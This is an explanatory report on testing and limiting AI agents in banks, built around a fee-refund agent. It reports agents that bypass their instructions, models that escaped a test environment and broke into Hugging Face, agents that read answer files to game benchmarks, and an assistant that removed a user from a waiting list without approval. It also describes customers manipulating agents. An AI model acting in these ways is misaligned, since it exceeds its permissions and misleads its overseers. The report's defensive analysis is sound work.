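Suppose the refund agent's profile runs until the end of the month and the vendor replaces the model on the 12th. A model change that can alter tested behaviour voids the profile, even if the profile has not expired. The agent does not stop automatically, so the bank's governance committee has to decide whether to pause it, return to the old model if the vendor still offers it, or accept the risk of running the agent without a current profile.

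The bank then retests whatever depends on the model, such as whether the agent recognises a mortgage question as outside its domain and whether a customer can persuade it to give a refund the policy forbids. If the new version tries even once to credit another customer's account, it breaches a floor, and the bank cannot reissue the profile however much the average has improved.

The payment system enforces the $50 cap whichever model is in use, so a brief check of the cap may be enough. Hsu and colleagues allow partial retesting but have not settled which changes need a full evaluation. The OCC also recognises in its framework that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or outside suppliers can change its behaviour, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

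Suppose the bank then adds a tool for changing a customer's postal address. Changing an address is an internal write, class A5, which the profile prohibits. The claim becomes false as soon as the tool's credential works, even if the agent never uses the tool. To keep the tool, the bank has to issue a new profile with A5 in the permitted set and test the agent with all three tools.

A thief who had got into a customer's app could ask the agent to change the address and then order a replacement card. Restoring the old address would not bring back the money spent on the card. A bank that looked only for higher classes would miss this danger, because A5 ranks below the refunds that the agent could already make. The validity clause covers this case because it mentions any material change to the tools, but someone has to judge what is material, and an owner who wants to keep the agent running has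 a reason to count few changes as material.

### The World Economic Forum's authorisation record

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a similar record for any industry, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). It too applies to one deployment in one workflow. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, the controls, the evidence, monitoring and incidents, and the people who signed it off.

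An ACAP sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. A $60 refund would be conditional, and the bank would record it in a register with the reason it matters, whether staff can reverse it, the check required beforehand, the approver and how to escalate it. In the profile of Hsu and colleagues, the same rule would be one control among many. The register is probably more useful to the employee handling the refund, but the profile's twelve standard classes are more useful to a supervisor comparing two banks, because organisations using an ACAP can define their categories differently.

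The ACAP also governs how an agent gains authority. A new agent starts with the minimum access it needs, and the organisation sets "promotion gates", the evidence it requires before allowing more. To raise the refund cap from $50 to $200, the bank might require three months without a wrong payment, followed by new sign-offs. Hsu and colleagues leave these decisions to the bank's existing governance. An incident can also trigger re-authorisation under the ACAP, even when nobody has changed the agent.

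Under the playbook, an agent called by another agent may use only the permissions that both hold. If a complaints agent that can read accounts and reply to customers calls the refund agent, the refund agent may read and reply for that task but may not pay refunds. Without this rule, an agent could use another agent to do something its owner had forbidden it to do. The rule does not remove every risk, and the World Economic Forum warns that individually certified agents can still breach a policy through their combined behaviour. Hsu and colleagues therefore want tests of the whole group, including tests of actions that take several agents to complete.

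The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners and presents the ACAP as an early contribution. A bank could use an ACAP to decide what an agent may do and a profile to show outsiders that the limits hold, but it would have to enter much of the same information in both.

### What an accurate profile can permit

If the bank raised the refund cap to $5,000 and gave the agent a credential for every customer's account, the agent could still hold a Level 3 profile, provided the profile recorded both facts and an independent assessor confirmed them. The deployment would be reckless even though the Level 3 claim was true. Hsu and colleagues deliberately made the control axis descriptive, leaving the choice of controls to the institution and its regulators. US regulators have set few specific limits so far, since their model-risk guidance of April 2026 excluded agentic AI and the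 OCC's later framework creates no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains. Anyone relying on a profile should therefore check what the agent is allowed to do before looking at the profile's level.

The profile is also limited to operational reliability and leaves fairness, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. An agent could meet every floor in the sample above and still grant refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English.

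Hsu and colleagues have not yet compiled profiles for real deployments, and they do not know which entries, if any, predict incidents. They acknowledge that banks and vendors have an incentive to choose flattering classifications, and their main remedy is treating any claim without evidence as unprofiled. They wrote the draft for finance and think it could work in other sectors if specialists defined the operational domains.

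### Agents built on a shared platform

Keeping a separate profile for each agent becomes impractical when employees build their own. If each of the 20,000 people building agents at BNY had just one, and each profile lasted a month, the bank would need 240,000 profiles a year. Most would contain little information, because the platform determines what an agent can reach. They could also miss a fault that every agent shares, such as a standard platform credential that gives too much access.

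Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile to deal with this, which sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. No session may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a stated check, and no session may reach data outside its authorised context. The software also makes any action class outside a stated set unavailable. A bank might set the ceiling at autonomy tier T2 and action classes A1 to A5. An employee's agent would then have no means of sending money, whatever instructions she gave it. The platform keeps a permanent record of the tools, data and permissions that each session received. Because the profile claims that every session stays within these limits, a single session that exceeded them would refute it.

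Each agent still has its own profile, which refers to the baseline and becomes void if the baseline does. The platform can generate most of a Level 1 profile from its records, and an independent assessor verifies the platform once for all its agents. This makes thousands of profiles practical, but the independent assurance covers only containment. A verified platform can stop a summarising agent from sending a payment, but the summary may still be wrong.

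The method requires a closed list of approved tools, with a record of each version. Institutions with many older systems may be unable to produce such a list, and Hsu and colleagues have asked for comments on whether to accommodate them. Hsu and colleagues also concede that a baseline concentrates risk and that nobody has yet worked out how to test a platform's claim across many agents. If a tester found one session that exceeded the ceiling, the bank would have to void every profile on the platform at once and then choose between halting thousands of agents and running them without valid profiles.

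## Testing before release

The claims in an agent's profile are unproven until someone runs the agent and tries to make it violate them. Hsu and colleagues want the agent's stated scope to determine the test environment and the failure thresholds. For the fee-refund agent, that means testing in a copy of the chat window and payment system, with invented customers, so that a wrong refund costs nothing.

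Conventional testing feeds a program an input and compares the output with the expected one. As Mirto and colleagues point out, this works only if testers can write the requirement as an exact output, which doesn't suit an agent whose instructions include "hand over to staff when unsure". Because an agent can behave differently each time, testers usually specify the right outcome, let the agent choose how to reach it, and run each test several times.

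### One test from start to finish

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, built *τ-bench*, a test of this kind for customer service. In one scenario, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and to know both amounts.

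A second language model plays Mei, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. These instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The simulated customer receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it words its requests differently in each run.

The agent has a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change data. Its database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools enforce some of the rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that the customer does not have on file. In a second set of tasks, for an airline, the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for, and no tool corrects it if it is wrong.

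When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the only correct final state, in which Mei has returned the bottle and exchanged nothing. It also checks that the agent's replies contain both savings, $54.04 and $41.64. The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent fails if it gets either part wrong. It may look up whatever it likes on the way.

This scoring is quick and needs no judge, but it can pass an agent that broke the rules. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, as the policy requires. If the fee-refund agent opened a stranger's account before paying the right refund, the final balances would still be correct, so a bank would also have to check the log of tool calls.

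The scoring also requires each task to have only one correct outcome, which is hard to arrange. If the instructions omit Mei's preferred payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one in each run. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that the agent rarely or never completed.

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Newer models do far better, but one of the early experiments is still useful for designing tests. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's score fell by only about 4 points on the shop tasks, but from 33 to 11 per cent on the airline tasks. The shop's rules were close to common sense, so the agent could mostly guess them. A bank that wants to know whether its agent obeys the fee policy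 should therefore test it on rules that nobody would guess.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

Yao and colleagues measure how consistently an agent succeeds with pass^k, the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, that task contributes *p*ᵏ to the average. Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores.

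| Success rate by task | Average | Calculation for k = 8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 0.9⁸ | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁸ | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 90% |

If the test matches real demand, all three agents will get about 10,000 of 100,000 requests wrong. The bank can prevent more of the third agent's errors, because it can identify the tasks that agent fails and send those requests to staff. The first agent might fail on any request, so no rule about which requests to accept would help.

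Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate for the task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20 per cent, because a choice of eight runs avoids the one failure only if the failure is among the two left out. The estimate is noisy for a single task, but it is right on average, so the noise shrinks when testers average over many tasks.

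GPT-4o completed more than 60 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25 per cent. Software developers often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That measure suits code because a developer can try several versions and keep the one that works, but a bank can't do the same with refunds it has already paid.

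### Newer versions and a test for banking

Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added 114 telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent use tools, as in technical support. These tasks no longer distinguish between the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3 per cent on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard.

The current version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026 and includes a finance test, τ-Banking. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes a fictional financial company with 698 internal documents on 21 product categories. To handle a disputed card payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in the documents. Sierra reports that the average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6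 documents.

At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 per cent of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave the model exactly the documents it needed, the score rose only to about 40 per cent, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Artificial Analysis runs the test independently of Sierra, and its *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* lists a best score of 51.3 per cent by late 2026, from Qwen3.8 Max. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind.

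The best score has therefore doubled, but the leading models still fail almost half the tasks. A bank's own agent might fail less often, because every task in the benchmark is difficult, whereas many real customers only want to know why they paid a fee. The score also doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones, since an agent fails a task whether it does nothing or credits the wrong amount.

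τ³-bench also has a voice version, which reuses 278 of the text tasks. On these, text agents that reason before answering complete about 85 per cent, and text agents that don't reason complete about 54 per cent. Voice agents manage only 26 to 38 per cent in calls with background noise, accents and interruptions. Often the agent mishears one letter of a name or code, fails to verify the caller and can't recover. A bank that tested its agent in a chat window would learn little about how it would do on the telephone.

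*τ-bench (airline, original)*, from Princeton's agent-testing project HAL (Holistic Agent Leaderboard), lists known problems in 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If an answer key requires a refund that the policy forbids, an agent has to break the policy to pass. Sierra corrected tasks in all the older domains for τ³-bench, using audits by outsiders, including Amazon, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable. A bank that writes its own test cases should have someone else check the answers, since even a widely used public benchmark had these mistakes.

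### Reliability compared with capability

An agent can score well on average and still behave erratically, so Narayanan and his colleagues at Princeton measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on the 26 airline tasks without known faults and on GAIA, 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files.

| Property | What the team did | What it found |
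|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in another |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail | Agents coped well with faults and new formats, less well with rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was in its answer | Stated confidence became more accurate on average, but often failed to identify the wrong answers |
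| Safety | Had a language model check the records for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy. In Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, which answers 17 per cent of tasks correctly, has more consistent outcomes than most of the others.

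Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. When the team reworded requests with typing errors and abbreviations like those in real customers' messages, agents kept between 76 and 96 per cent of their accuracy. This matters for the fee-refund agent because customers will rarely phrase a question as the bank's testers did.

Predictability includes calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, for example about 80 per cent of the time when it says it is 80 per cent confident. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that claims 80 per cent confidence in everything and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish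 successes from failures.

The fee-refund agent needs discrimination because it is supposed to hand over to staff when its confidence is low. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.57 for discrimination on the airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A bank that relied on such an agent's confidence to trigger handoffs would miss many of its errors and send staff many requests that the agent could have handled. Fixed triggers, such as a refund above $50 or an unconfirmed payment, would be safer.

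The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 even though it broke a rule in about 5 per cent of cases, with an average severity of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Narayanan's team treats safety as a minimum requirement and excludes it from the overall reliability score.

The team reports a small overall gain in reliability. The gain was moderate on the airline tasks but barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

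Whether the gain in reliability is small depends partly on the scale, however. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents already score above 0.9 on robustness, so a third of the index has little room to rise. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, which means the gap to a perfect score shrinks from 0.31 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.13 for the highest. The lack of progress on GAIA is stronger evidence for the team's conclusion, although it comes from one benchmark and one harness.

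According to the team, greater capability will by itself make agents reliable only if they become perfectly accurate, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and predictable. No current agent is close to that on realistic tasks. The best agent completes 83 per cent of the corrected airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. At that level, it matters a great deal whether the agent fails on the same few tasks or could fail on any of them.

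### What a clean test proves

Suppose a bank runs 300 independent test conversations with an AI agent and the agent makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. The agent could still fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 real conversations.

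If *n* runs are all clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The bank needs about 3,000 clean runs to get the bound down to 0.1 per cent. Even a perfect score on the 26 corrected airline tasks, with one run of each, would leave a bound of about 11 per cent.

The calculation requires independent runs. If the bank ran 60 scenarios five times each, the 300 runs might provide little more evidence than 60, because an agent that handles a scenario correctly once is likely to do so again. With 60 independent runs, the bound is about 5 per cent. Repeating scenarios is the right way to measure consistency, but adding new ones does more to lower the bound.

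If the agent fails one of the 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. The bank may then correct the agent's instructions and repeat the same 300 tests without a failure. That shows the correction worked on those cases, but the bank needs new cases to claim the 1 per cent bound, because it adjusted the agent to fit the old ones.

The test cases must also resemble real use. If the testers write only polite questions in full sentences, the bound applies only to questions of that kind. Armed forces face the same problem, and have independent testers try systems under realistic conditions, a process called operational test and evaluation. A bank could take its cases from past customer conversations, with personal details removed, though customers may write differently once they know they are talking to an AI agent.

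Even a representative sample contains few examples of rare events. If 1 per cent of conversations involve an attempt at fraud, 300 random conversations will contain about three. An agent that resists all three could still fail on as many as 63 per cent of attempts, at the same 95 per cent confidence. The bank therefore needs a separate test with hundreds of attempted frauds. It should report that result separately, because combining ordinary and fraudulent cases in artificial proportions doesn't give the failure rate in service.

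### Choosing difficult cases

Many failures occur close to a limit. For the fee-refund agent, testers would try refunds of $49.99, $50 and $50.01. They would also try two $30 fees in a single request, a fee that the bank has already refunded, and a joint account whose other holder asked for the same refund yesterday. Some of these cases will expose gaps in the policy. For example, if the bank hasn't decided whether the $50 limit applies to each fee or to each conversation, testers can't judge the agent's response to the two $30 fees until it does.

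Tool failures need separate tests. Narayanan's team made tools fail at random, with timeouts, server errors, refused connections and incomplete data. Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to these faults, but the test may have been easier than it sounds. The published procedure introduces a fault into 20 per cent of calls, then makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. If the software makes these attempts itself, as the team's sample code does, an error reaches the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls, and usually in none of the calls in a ten-call task.

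In the sample code, a call that ends in an error never takes effect, so the test cannot show whether an agent would repeat a refund that went through without confirmation. To test this, the bank should set its mock payment system to pay the refund but withhold the confirmation. It should then check whether the customer received one refund or two.

Instructions can also conflict. A customer may claim that a branch manager promised a refund that the policy forbids, or threaten to complain. Narayanan's team counts it as a violation if an agent gives in to emotional appeals, threats or unverified claims of authority. The bank's documents may also conflict, for example if a new notice suspends goodwill refunds that the old guide still allows. The testers should decide beforehand which document takes precedence and when the agent should ask a member of staff.

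These tests need a pass mark that allows for variation between runs. Narayanan's team suggests criteria such as success in at least 95 per cent of runs. That could be reasonable for testing whether an agent explains a fee clearly, but the bank would fail an agent that tried even once to pay a stranger.

### High scores without the work

Agents can score well on a test without doing the task. They may find the answers in the test environment or on the internet, or the scoring may accept a result they didn't earn. An agent may do this without intending to cheat, since looking for useful information is part of its job.

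The Princeton team found three such problems when it audited its GAIA tests. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, the names of other files revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team removed the answers, changed the file names and blocked the sites. In December 2025 it had also withdrawn a set of results from its airline leaderboard because one agent's worked examples included tasks from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

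Scoring by final state can pass an agent that does nothing. If the right response is to refuse a refund, for example, inaction leaves the database in the correct state. Testers can also require the agent to explain the refusal to the customer, and can pair each such case with a similar one in which the refund is due. An agent that always refuses will then fail half the cases.

Test designers can also keep some cases secret and generate new ones by changing names, amounts and data formats. Narayanan's team recommends generated tests partly because agents cannot look up the answers. Reading a sample of successful runs takes longer, but it can reveal shortcuts that the designers did not think to block.

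### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the agent works on real cases without affecting them. While staff answer customers, a bank gives the agent the same messages and replaces the agent's refund tool with one that only records the request. The bank then compares the agent's decisions with its staff's. This largely solves the problem of unrealistic test cases without risking customers' money, although the agent still handles their data.

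Shadow testing, which compares an agent's responses with an employee's without showing the agent's to the customer, works best for single decisions, such as whether a fee qualifies for a refund. In a longer conversation, the customer responds to the employee, not the agent, so the comparison becomes less useful as soon as the two ask different questions. Customers also can't try to manipulate an agent they don't know is there. When the agent and the employee disagree, the employee may be wrong, so someone has to review the disagreements.

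A staged release then gives the agent real authority gradually. At first, staff might approve every refund. Next, the agent might serve 1 per cent of customers with a $10 cap, then 10 per cent with a $25 cap, and finally everyone with the full $50. The pilot of DBS's credit-assessment agents was a first stage of this kind. Narayanan's team suggests that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a pilot into full service. These minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy, since an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may still be useful to an employee who checks its work.

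Small stages can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Suppose the agent would pay 3,000 refunds a month in full service. At 1 per cent of customers, it would pay about 30 a month, so the bank would need more than eight years, rather than one month, to collect the 3,000 error-free refunds that bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.1 per cent. The bank will therefore have to expand the release before it knows how often rare failures occur, and the caps limit the losses from them in the meantime.

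The count also depends on someone noticing the failures. A customer who receives too little will probably complain, but one who receives $35 by mistake has little reason to, so staff should check a random sample of all refunds at every stage. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the bank should restart the count.

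## Limits on access, actions and amounts

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so a bank also has to limit the damage an agent can do when one occurs. The bank can limit which systems the agent can access, which actions it can take there, and how much it can do before someone stops it.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

The bank could put the fee-refund agent's $50 limit in the agent's written instructions or, as in the sample profile, in the payment system. The model receives a written instruction as text, together with everything the customer types. The instruction makes the agent less likely to request a $60 refund, but the model may misapply it, or a customer may persuade the model to ignore it. The payment system only compares the requested amount with the limit, so nothing in the conversation affects the result of that check.

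Agents may bypass their instructions to achieve a goal, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote this guidance with cyber security agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. US banks drew a similar lesson after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. One source in a November Hindustan Times report said the episode showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

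An enforced limit helps only if it is narrow enough. The Five Eyes agencies imagine an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If the agent had been able to write only where the patches go, it could not have deleted the logs, however the employee worded the request.

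The bank still needs written instructions for matters of judgement, such as whether a long-standing customer deserves a goodwill refund. No simple program can decide that, so the bank lets the model decide and uses enforced limits to cap the cost of a bad decision.

### One refund, check by check

Suppose a customer asks for a $35 fee back and the model generates a refund request. Software outside the model then processes the request in seven steps.

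| Step | What the software does | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirms that the request comes from the registered refund agent | Another program posing as the agent |
| Credential | Confirms that the credential is still valid and covers this customer's account | Use of a credential stolen from an earlier conversation |
| Permitted tool | Looks for the refund tool on the agent's approved list | A call to the general payments tool |
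| Amount | Compares $35 with the $50 limit and looks for an earlier refund of the same fee | A $60 refund, or a second refund of one fee |
| Running total | Adds $35 to the day's refunds and compares the sum with a $5,000 cap | A burst of small refunds |
| Execution | Pays the customer's own account once, under a unique reference | A duplicate payment after a timeout |
| Record | Logs the request, the result of each check and the payment | Nothing, but staff can use it to find and correct errors |

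The running total is the hardest of these to get right, because the agent may be holding hundreds of conversations at once. Suppose it has paid out $4,960 today when two customers each ask for $35. If the software checks both requests before either payment goes through, it approves both, because each alone would bring the total to $4,995, which is within the cap. The two payments together bring the total to $5,030, which is over it.

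*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a control system for financial agents that can avoid this. The system quotes an action, reserves the amount, confirms the hold, gives final authorisation, executes or blocks the action, and reconciles the result. In the refund example, the first request would reserve its $35 and raise the total to $4,995, so the system would reject the second before sending any money. If a payment timed out, the hold could stay in place until reconciliation showed whether the customer had received the money.

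The software also has to repeat the checks for every request. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, a customer-service agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component can use those old permissions to reach account-management functions, and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Singapore's proposed checkpoint

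In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution. It developed the proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with eight industry members, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

*MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes four components. The agent's identity must match an entry in a register before any other check begins. A rulebook contains the controls, which are drawn from regulation, the institution's policies, product rules and users' mandates. A "disposition engine" compares the proposed action with those controls, then denies, escalates, automatically executes or observes it. A tamper-evident log records every decision.

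For the fee-refund agent, the engine might execute a $35 refund, escalate a $60 one to staff and deny a payment to a stranger. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the five factors that SAFR uses to calibrate the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. The engine might escalate a tenth $35 refund to the same customer in a month because it is unusual, even though each refund is small.

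Software can compare an amount with a limit exactly, but it can often only estimate whether the evidence supports a refund. The agent supplies much of that evidence in a record of what it intends to do and why. The SAFR paper acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate the agent into producing a false but consistent record. The checkpoint should therefore consult the bank's own ledger if, for example, the agent reports that the bank charged a fee twice. Boksic recommends comparing the agent's account with an independent log of its tool calls. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software that keeps such logs, but the advice applies whichever software a bank uses.

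Hsu and colleagues consider SAFR more prescriptive than their Agent Reliability Profile. But the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR does not constitute regulatory guidance or supervisory expectations, so firms are free to ignore it. Rajah & Tann Asia reports that firms have already applied it to payments, wealth management and client engagement, though this doesn't show how often it stops a bad action.

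### Access that fits the task

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. The Five Eyes agencies' examples of excess include a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess access may cause no trouble for months. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The company is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent at work. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone without access gains it by manipulating a program that has it.

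The bank could limit the use of stolen credentials by issuing the refund agent a new one for each conversation, valid for one customer's account and only until the conversation ends. A thief who copied it would have minutes to use it. If several agents shared a permanent key, a thief could use it at any time, and staff would struggle to tell which agent had leaked it. The agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that agents prove their identity again before every privileged call.

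Testers provoke agents into misbehaving, so they need to keep test agents away from real accounts. One mistake in the set-up can give a test agent access to them. For instance, if the test copy of the refund agent holds a live credential, its refunds will pay out real money.

Network restrictions limit where data can go. The refund agent needs connections to its model, the account system and the payment system. If the bank blocks every other address, the agent can't send account details to an outside website, even if a customer persuades it to try. The bank has to keep the list of approved connections up to date, since an outdated list may leave the agent with access it no longer needs. The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs and the power to change their own permissions. An agent with those powers could hide its actions or remove its other limits.

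### The exposure bound

With caps in place, a bank can calculate in advance how much money a runaway agent could pay out. Let *a* be the largest amount per action, *r* the largest number of actions per minute, and *t* the number of minutes until someone stops the agent. The exposure is

E = a × r × t

An agent that wrongly pays 20 refunds a minute, at $50 each, would lose $15,000 in 15 minutes. A $5,000 daily cap would stop it after 100 refunds, or five minutes. The loss would be less than $5,000 if the agent had already paid some genuine refunds that day, because they count towards the cap too.

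The bank chooses *a* and *r*, but *t* depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If nobody noticed for eight hours overnight, the formula would give $480,000. The daily cap is more dependable because it works even if nobody is watching. If the total resets at midnight, however, an agent that goes wrong at 11.55 p.m. can pay out $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 in the five minutes after. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this. The cap also has to cover all the agent's conversations together, since a separate $5,000 allowance for each would limit very little.

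Tightening the rate limit may be the least disruptive option for the bank. An agent that pays 3,000 refunds a month averages 100 a day, or one every few minutes during working hours. A limit of two a minute would rarely delay a customer but would cut the 15-minute exposure from $15,000 to $1,500. Halving the $50 limit would cut the exposure only to $7,500 and send more customers to staff.

The bank can also cap the length of each conversation and the number of tool calls in it. Otherwise, a patient customer could try hundreds of wordings until one worked. The Five Eyes agencies recommend interrupting long-running tasks, partly to disrupt attacks.

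All these caps are designed to limit fast losses. An agent that wrongly refunds $35 each to 20 customers a day stays far below every cap, but costs the bank $21,000 in a 30-day month. Staff would have to find that error by checking samples of refunds.

The formula also omits harm that has no price. If the look-up credential covered every account, an agent making 20 look-ups a minute could reveal 300 customers' records in 15 minutes, and the calculated exposure would be zero. The agent could also refuse refunds to people who were owed them.

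In a case from August 2026 that involved no payment, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News. A bank can cap the number of non-financial actions, such as accounts opened per hour or cards blocked per day, but even one wrongly blocked card can leave a customer stranded abroad.

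The calculation also assumes that every payment passes through the checks. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) of the Spanish bank Santander, makes the same assumption in its design for controlling groups of agents. The researchers would narrow or reject the design wherever important actions could bypass the checks.

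### What US banks changed after July 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened the limits on their own agents after the Hugging Face incident, according to unnamed sources cited by the Hindustan Times. Four said banks were limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and isolating test environments from daily operations. Individual sources said banks were also limiting how long agents can keep working and how much work they do, and preparing backup processes in case they have to shut an agent down.

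These measures closely match the Five Eyes agencies' advice, but it is hard to judge how much has changed. Three sources said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. The reported measures also come without figures, so a bank that limited its agents to an hour of continuous work and one that allowed them a week would both fit the description.

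### Outside agents with customers' passwords

Banks can't apply most of these limits to a customer's own agent. An assistant such as Meta's Muse that logs in with the customer's username and password can do anything the customer can. It might be able to move the whole balance, while the fee-refund agent can pay out only $50 at a time. The bank also can't check the assistant's identity or cancel its credentials separately from the customer's.

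On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts, some apparently going beyond their users' instructions. Sources confirmed to Reuters the same day that major banks were blocking such agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

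There is little evidence of harm. Neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that a customer had lost money. A banking source told Reuters that an agent's activity is not automatically unauthorised if the customer willingly shared the login. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that most of the agents were acting for customers who had given them access. In his view, such access may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack.

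Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. According to National Law Review, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move customers' money from current accounts paying about 0.1 per cent to alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. On a balance of $10,000, a customer would gain $320 to $490 a year. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan's own Smart Cash pilot would also move customers' money to earn more interest, so the bank evidently doesn't object to all automatic transfers. Whatever the banks' motives, giving an agent a customer's password is a security problem, because the agent can then do far more than most tasks need.

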